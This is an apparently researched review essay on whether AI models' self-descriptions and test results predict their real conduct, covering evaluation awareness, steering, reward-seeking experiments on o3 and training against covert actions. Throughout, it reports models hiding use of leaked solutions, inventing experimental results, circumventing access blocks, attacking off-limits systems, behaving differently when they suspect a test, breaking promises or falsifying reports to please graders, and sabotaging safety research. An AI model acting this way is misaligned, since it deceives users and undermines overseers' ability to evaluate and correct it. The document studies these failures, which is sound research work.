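Taubenfeld and colleagues, a team led from Google, compared what 25 models said about their advice with the advice they gave. The team began with 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and kept the 155 they could reword as ways of advising people. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people try this when they are upset with someone.

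A language model wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. In each scenario, a user asks for advice on a choice between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, and only those that all three accepted went to the ten people who judged the actions. The models answered each scenario 20 times in their own words, but had to recommend one action in at most two sentences.

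The models also rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. All 25 rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher than others on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice.

This comparison used only scenarios in which less than 70 percent of people agreed on the better action. In one excluded scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged it preferred waiting, though Grok 4 recommended booking. A model may recommend waiting because waiting is plainly sensible, even if the model usually encourages people to act on impulse. Scenarios with such an obvious answer are close to should-do questions and leave less room for a model's own tendency than scenarios that divide people. When Taubenfeld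 and colleagues included all the scenarios, self-descriptions and advice matched even less well.

The result on impulsiveness is less striking than it sounds. How often a model recommends the impulsive action depends on how tempting the scenarios make it, so a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to recommending it half the time. People were also divided about these scenarios, so a model that recommended the impulsive action slightly more than half the time may have advised much as they would.

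The self-ratings' failure to rank the models correctly is better evidence that self-descriptions don't forecast advice. But all the self-ratings for impulsiveness fell in the lower half of the scale, and a narrow range can hide a real relationship. Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked, separately for each model, whether it followed the statements it agreed with most. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits the models tended to follow a statement less when they agreed with it more strongly.

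Advice is also a limited kind of behavior, and the study's outcome measure is itself an SJT. A model that tells someone to book the trip spends no money, and it might still ask permission before buying anything for a user. The study therefore shows that two kinds of answers disagree, but it can't show which is closer to what the model does when it acts.

### Self-descriptions and behavior in experiments

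Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used tasks in which a model has to do more than describe itself or give advice. Twelve models completed questionnaires about the Big Five traits and self-regulation, the ability to control one's behavior and pursue goals. They then did tasks adapted from experiments on people:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad cards lost them.
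- For social bias, it matched names typical of different groups with positive and negative words.
- For honesty, it stated its confidence in its answers to factual questions, some of them about invented things, and then stated it again on review.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

Research on people suggests how traits should relate to behavior on these tasks. Extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. Among the models, only about 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

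The 52 percent shows that the models' traits didn't relate to behavior as people's do, but a questionnaire could still be useful. If models that described themselves as agreeable reliably gave in to users less often, an evaluator could use the questionnaire to forecast sycophancy. The 24 percent matters more for forecasting. Chance should make about 5 percent of associations significant at the usual threshold, so some self-descriptions probably did carry information about behavior, but an evaluator couldn't have known in advance which ones, or in which direction.

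The largest models did somewhat better. Associations had the same direction as in humans 64 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model, but only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance. All of these models are old, and none of the twelve was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

Another weakness of the analysis is that a model could fail it even if its self-description were accurate and very stable. For each model, Han and colleagues checked whether self-descriptions and behavior varied together across repeated runs with slightly different settings. If Ana, the reliable employee, filled in the same questionnaire 27 times, her answers would vary a little, but those small changes would predict almost nothing about her work, even if her average score described her well.

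A second experiment avoids the problem by changing the self-descriptions on purpose. When prompted to be agreeable, models described themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little, and inconsistently across three wordings of the prompt. When the prompt described someone with strong self-regulation, the self-descriptions changed again, but risk-taking did not change significantly. The prompts clearly affected the questionnaire more than the tasks, though sycophancy may be a poor measure of agreeableness, since a friendly person can still stick to a moral opinion.

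### When one test predicts another

Yost and colleagues, whose models played police officers, report better results for SJTs. They estimated latent traits, which are inferred statistically from patterns of choices. Agreeableness correlated .70 with EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, when measured by the SJT and .51 when measured by an ordinary questionnaire. The SJT was the better predictor for nearly every trait.

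The results for honesty are harder to interpret. Officers who more often chose honest and humble responses scored lower on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. This is probably because the two tests measure different things under similar names. A modest officer who wouldn't accept a bribe can still believe a popular myth. An evaluator going only by the tests' names would have predicted a positive correlation.

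EmoBench and TruthfulQA are benchmarks, standard sets of questions with scoring keys. They are a weaker criterion than conduct because a model can do well on them just by giving approved answers. A prompt that makes a model pick considerate responses on an SJT may make it do the same on EmoBench, and the scores will then correlate even if nothing else about its behavior changes. Ployhart and Ehrhart's comparison of test scores with self-ratings had a similar weakness. A police department would rather know whether the model admits a mistake when it writes a report, which neither benchmark measures.

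Yost and colleagues also found that the scenario accounted for 38.9 percent of the variation in choices, and average differences between the officers for only 3.8 percent. Even an accurate trait score may therefore predict a single decision poorly, although it could still help predict an average over many decisions.

### Tests of conduct

Developers also test what models do while working, and publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 allows a comparison of three such tests. In the first, other models put the tested model through about 4,100 investigations and score its conduct. The second, MASK, measures how often a model contradicts its stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. In the third, the files for a coding task contain the solution, and Anthropic counts how often the model uses it without telling the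 user.

| Compared with Mythos 5.1 | Overall conduct in the investigations | Honesty on MASK | Honesty about leaked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Slightly better | Better | Worse |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Worse | Better | Better, but perhaps by chance |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Worse | Better | Better, but perhaps by chance |

Someone who wanted honest reports about code and chose Opus 5 over Mythos 5.1 for its higher MASK score would have picked the model that hid more leaked solutions. Even Mythos 5.1 used leaked solutions without saying so 70.1 percent of the time. The last test was small, so the order might change with more data. But the mismatch is also plausible, because Mythos 5.1 lost points on MASK mainly for following instructions to assert falsehoods it considered harmless, such as that the moon landing was faked. That may have little to do with whether it tells a programmer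 where a solution came from.

Anthropic also found a case like that of Ben, who knew the right response and didn't choose it. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer game in a session where it couldn't run code, then told the user that one had won decisively "in my runs". Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and at that point the tool's output described an experiment that the model had never run. Asking the model whether one should invent results would hardly have revealed this problem.

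OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and removed the final turn of each conversation. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a replacement, with another model simulating the software tools. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. That is 53 percent fewer, though with so few cases the true reduction could plausibly be about 30 to 70 percent.

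Astra also behaved better in tests designed to provoke misconduct. When a warning or an access error blocked a task, Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. In very hard hacking exercises with an off-limits system planted as bait, Sol attacked the bait 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. The two models ranked in the same order in these tests as in the simulated work, but with only two models that could easily happen by chance.

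The tests were much less useful for forecasting how often the models would misbehave. Both models received serious flags on well under 1 percent of the simulated tasks. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

### Can a model tell a test from real work?

A simulated job predicts how a model will act in a real one only if the model behaves similarly in both. Job applicants know when they are taking a test, and they answer differently when the result affects whether they are selected. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's ability to recognize a test, or its stated belief that it is taking one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from ones that resembled ordinary use.

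*EvalDetectBench* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement with 12 newer models. Its score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives .5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The four open-source models scored between .78 and .81.

The wording of the question affects the answer, as it does with SJTs. On two sets of coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 put the probability that the transcript was a test at .05 or less when the question concerned its motivation, but above .89 when the question concerned its origin. A model can apparently recognize that a task comes from a test set and still treat the request in it as ordinary work.

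A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Developers therefore search the reasoning a model writes before it answers for mentions of being tested. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at the highest setting. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, the figure was 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for Sol, compared with 0.76 percent in the original conversations. The original conversations came from a mix of models, so the simulation may not account for all of the increase.

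A model can also be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant awareness that the model didn't always put into words. Researchers can look for such awareness with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites Devbunova's warning that a probe may respond to a prompt's format rather than to awareness. If all the tests in a sample are multiple-choice, for example, a probe that detects multiple-choice questions will seem to detect awareness.

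*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the models judging Claude's conduct are mostly from Claude's own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Evaluators sometimes decline to draw conclusions for this reason. Apollo found low rates of misconduct in Astra but doesn't consider them substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. The system card, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that the model often recognized the tests, so its behavior might not represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios,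 but that progress is hard to interpret if newer models are also better at recognizing those scenarios.

### Does a model behave better when it suspects a test?

Evaluators can sort a model's runs by whether its reasoning mentions a test, and compare how often it misbehaves in each group. Suppose a model attempts blackmail in half of the runs where it writes that the situation seems real, but in only a tenth of those where it writes that the situation seems staged. The model may have held back because it suspected a test, but the comparison shows only a correlation. Careful reasoning might lead a model both to notice flaws in the scenario and to reject blackmail, in which case the suspicion itself would make no difference.

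OpenAI made a comparison of this kind with its simulated coding work. Astra received 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57 percent fewer in tasks where neither model mentioned a test. That difference is well within chance. If Astra had received fewer flags only because it more often suspected a test, its advantage should have shrunk in those tasks, so the mentions of a test don't explain it.

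Unspoken awareness of being tested could still affect the results. OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The simulation's realism is somewhat reassuring. When another model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

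A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave well. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes seemed to recognize a test and behaved well without mentioning the test. In one long simulated conversation with a lonely and dependent user, the model kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist, while its internal activity suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. In other cases the model seemed to think that the environment was fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Most of these transcripts came from a set that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

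A model may even behave worse because it treats the situation as unreal. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly.

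If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, these results overstate the danger of using it for real work. But the Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. The Institute has begun further experiments because the effect on Astra's behavior remains unclear.

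### Changing the awareness itself

Researchers get better causal evidence when they change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the scenario the same. They can do this with a technique called steering, in which they look for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then weaken it while the model works. If the model then behaves worse, the pattern was probably contributing to its good behavior.

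*Tim Hua's Shortform* summarizes an early example from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested, and sometimes more likely to give misaligned responses. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to have made at least some of its results look better than they otherwise would have.

Anthropic later steered Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, steering made the model more cooperative with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steering suppressed its evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. An evaluator who ignored this awareness would have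 been somewhat too optimistic about Mythos Preview, but would still have ranked it correctly against the older models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 similarly reports that recognizing tests had only modest effects on the model's behavior. The model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity suggested that it could largely distinguish tests from real use.

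The pattern that researchers weaken when they steer a model may also contribute to its suspicion in general. A less suspicious model might help with a harmful request because it believes the user's cover story. This would fit the results for Mythos Preview, where cooperation with misuse rose but deception hardly changed. Steering may also leave some awareness in place, so a small effect doesn't prove that awareness is harmless.

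Researchers don't fully understand what a model's awareness of being tested consists of. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a small OpenAI model towards sycophancy made it recognize tests more often, by about as much as steering it towards scheming did. Models trained to be more sycophantic also became better at noticing signs of a test. A model that recognizes a test may therefore have no hidden plan and may just be looking for what the researchers expect, much as an interviewee tries to work out what a question assesses.

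Researchers can test whether steering works by trying it on a model whose behavior they already know. Hua and colleagues trained models to act differently in tests than in ordinary use, and found that steering could make them act in a test more as they ordinarily do. Steering can therefore uncover a difference that researchers have planted, but one that arose by itself during training might depend on other patterns of internal activity and be harder to find.

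## Does training give a model the disposition or teach it the test?

Hua and colleagues deliberately made a model behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Developers could produce the same difference by accident, because they train models on approved conduct and then test them for it.

Messick's three effects of coaching have counterparts in models. Suppose developers train three models to admit when code they wrote has failed, and all three then score higher on an honesty test. One resembles Clara and has learned to confess when a prompt looks like the test. Another resembles David and always admitted failures in its work, but used to lose points on the test by writing a paragraph when the answer should have been a single letter. The third resembles Emma and now admits failures it used to hide, even on kinds of work it never saw in training.

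| What training did | Test score | Admits failures in unfamiliar work, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught a trick (Clara) | Rises | Rarely | Rarely |
| Removed confusion about the format (David) | Rises | Usually | Usually |
| Changed the conduct (Emma) | Rises | Rarely | Usually |

Developers therefore need to observe how a model handles unfamiliar work both before and after training. But they usually do this by giving it another test, and a model might learn a trick that works on tests in general.

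### A trick that works on any test

Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually an automatic program) scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds that scored well. A model can score well by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader rewards.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that notices it could pass software checks without solving the problem. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. Meinke calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. The model does what its developers intended here, but it might not if it thought the grader would miss the shortcut.

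A trick like Clara's works on only one kind of test, but reward-seeking works on any test that the model recognizes as a test. Good behavior on an unfamiliar test therefore can't rule out reward-seeking.

### Setting the grader against the developer

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to separate the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. A belief here is just information that the model repeats when asked and may act on. If a model is trying to please the grader, new information about what the grader likes should change its behavior.

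They didn't put this information in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. In one transcript, the prompt showed a conflict between users and a grader, and the model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

Instead, they had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and style guides. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In another set, the preferences are the other way round. They trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and calculated

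gap = share of double quotes when only the grader prefers them − share when only the leadership prefers them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Quotation marks make a good test because neither kind is better, so there is no other reason for the model's style to change.

In early trials, the training documents described only one party's preference, and the results were uninformative. For example, one model trying to please OpenAI's leadership was trained on documents in which EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. That inference is harder to make when the documents describe two parties who disagree.

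To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or the leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, since it initially leaned towards the grader and learned its new role least well. That is plausible, but it means the method could label a model reward-seeking when it actually has a weak preference for pleasing users.

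### How o3 changed during training

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

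Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against each of the other three (users, leadership and EU law). The gaps among those three changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences. But the shift toward the grader was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In a coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

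| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the larger gap. The late version also sided with the grader much more than the early one in a second task, where it could succeed only by falsifying a report.

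If a developer tested the late version after it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the model would keep its promise 91 percent of the time and look trustworthy. If it had learned the opposite about the grader, the same model would break its promise 87 percent of the time, even after also learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents.

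The early version's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suggest that perhaps so much text about honesty brought the subject to mind. The documents therefore changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader, though comparing the two sets should remove most of any effect they share.

Reinforcement learning seems to have given o3 a tendency to please graders that carried over from one task to another. The versions in the experiment are not the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training.

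### Other models

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. With gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one feature of coding style. With Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

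*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect of ordinary training. This was one person's course project, and a single failure to find an effect doesn't refute the result for o3. But it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models more reward-seeking. The amount of training or the kinds of task may matter.

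For newer models, the evidence comes from their internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such signs grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from representing the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. The model apparently used its idea of the grader to score well, but this doesn't show whether it would ignore its developers' wishes in order to score well.

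### Why training might favor pleasing the grader

A trait can spread through training even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model attempts a coding task 100 times and reasons about the grader in 20 of the attempts. It succeeds in 12 of those 20 (60 percent) and in 40 of the other 80 (50 percent). Reasoning about the grader therefore appears in 20 percent of all attempts but 23 percent of the successful ones (12 of 52). If each round of training replaced the old mix of attempts with copies of the successful ones, and the success rates stayed the same, reasoning about the grader would appear in about 61 percent of attempts after ten rounds.

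*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward

The covariance measures how much the trait and reward rise and fall together. In the example it is .016 and the average reward is .52, so the share rises by about 3 percentage points. In the paper's small simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. If no action showed the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

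The same arithmetic applies to honesty, which becomes more common if honest attempts score better. If a careless grader gives more credit to attempts that hide a failure, training makes the model hide failures more often.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It is meant to show which features of training make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change those features. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

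If developers give a model 10,000 training attempts on one task, it has 10,000 chances to learn a method that works only on that task. If they spread the same 10,000 attempts evenly over 100 tasks, it has only 100 chances to learn each task-specific method. But trying to work out what the grader rewards may help on every task, so the model can practice that in all 10,000 attempts.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, makes a similar argument with a toy model. The learner can reach a perfect score on each task either by reasoning about reward or by learning a skill specific to that task. Which approach it ends up using depends on how well each works at the start, how fast each improves and how much practice on one task helps on others. The learner can end up reasoning about reward even if it very rarely does so at first, as long as training includes enough different tasks. The rarer this reasoning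 is at the start, the more tasks it takes.

That result depends on two assumptions: that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specialized skills do. The post's author calls some of the other assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at one approach never helps with the other. A reader commented that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Careful work and accurate reporting may be just as general, in which case varied training should favor them too, provided that graders reward them reliably.

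The o3 experiment compared stages of one run and didn't vary the number of different tasks, so it doesn't test the prediction about variety. A direct test would train some copies of the same model on few kinds of task and others on many, with the same training budget, then measure reward-seeking in each.

### Training against covert actions

Developers can also train directly against bad conduct. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. They taught the models to reason from written principles against such behavior before acting. The models then took covert actions much less often, including in situations unlike those used in training, but they didn't stop entirely.

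The models also became more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. The improvement could therefore have come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. To find out whether recognition mattered, the team altered the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and more common when it didn't.

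Recognizing tests therefore accounts for some of the good behavior, though not necessarily most of it. Altering a model's reasoning may also affect its behavior in other ways. A sentence about an alignment test could remind the model of principles it had learned, much as the fake documents seem to have reminded the early version of o3 about honesty. The model might then behave better because of the reminder, even if being observed made no difference.

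Højmark and colleagues point out that, in the same study, the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They consider this preliminary support for the worry that a reward-seeking model may learn only what graders reward in the situations it has seen. A model that has learned that a particular grader penalizes withheld information has less reason to be open with a user than one that has learned to be open. If this is right, safety training might work better before a model has learned to think about graders.

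Adding more examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as a model that shares its developers' aims, so training doesn't favor either. Training can separate them only where the first model is wrong about the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that models do make such mistakes, but more training usually corrects them, and the correction may just make the model better at pleasing graders.

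### Good conduct beyond the training tasks

Training can still improve conduct beyond the situations it covers, which coaching rarely does, because training changes the model itself. In several experiments, models trained on a limited set of situations also behaved better in situations very different from those in the training set.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios from fields such as health, science and education. The scenarios targeted truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when prompts pushed the models to behave badly.

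In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this without access to OpenAI's data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The model improved in fields left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks. It also held up better against prompts that told it to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. If lack of room was the reason, the weak results are little evidence about whether the training works.

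A more direct attempt to raise test scores also produced gains elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. In a setup close to commercial coaching, the agents trained a model for about half an hour at a time, trying to raise its scores on public safety benchmarks without making it less capable.

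The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, and in audits where another model held long conversations with the trained one. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Memorized answers can't explain the gains on the unused benchmark, and a trick that works only on single questions is unlikely to work throughout a long conversation.

The length of a coaching program is a rough clue to what it teaches people. Length is of little use with models, because half an hour of training can change how a model behaves in conversations quite unlike the training questions.

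But all three experiments measured the results with more tests. A model that had become better at recognizing what safety evaluators want might have improved on all of them. Ordinary work, such as the coding tasks that OpenAI took from its employees' conversations, would be a better check because a model is less likely to suspect an evaluation.

When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in very different situations, the bad behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to look good. Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks and found that it also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic had not taught it to do either, and neither would earn credit on a safety test.

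Anthropic explains this with its persona selection model. On this account, training shapes the character that a model plays, so a model that learns to cheat also picks up the other traits of someone who would cheat. Højmark and colleagues describe another explanation, in which the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task properly. Under both explanations, training can change a broad tendency. If Anthropic is right, good conduct should spread in the same way, because training a model to admit that its code failed would make it play a more honest character in general.

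### Answers and reasons

If a model infers a character from its training, the reason for an answer may matter as much as the answer. Suppose two models each write code that fails and tell the user so, one because the user needs to know and the other because the grader checks for it. Training on answers alone rewards both, but only the first has a reason to admit the failure when no grader is present.

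Experiments on cheating offer some evidence that the same training answers can have different effects depending on the reason for them. In inoculation prompting, developers state in the training prompt that they want the model to cheat. The model still learns from examples of cheating, but it is now following instructions when it cheats. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies in which this partly prevented broader misconduct. They also cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which misconduct still spread.

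Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a particular party, teaching them reasons as well as actions. They first told a model whose wishes to follow. They then kept the examples in which it had done so, removed the instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if it wanted to please that party for its own sake. The examples were office-style tasks, but after training on them, the models showed the same loyalties when choosing a coding style. The rewritten reasoning may have helped the loyalties carry over to coding, but training on the actions alone might have been enough.

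A model can also learn to recite approved reasons, just as it learns approved answers. Højmark and colleagues point out that written reasoning often doesn't match the action that follows it. In their tests for reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. To find out what training on reasons adds, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same answers, include reasons for only one copy, and compare how the two behave in work that neither recognizes as a test.
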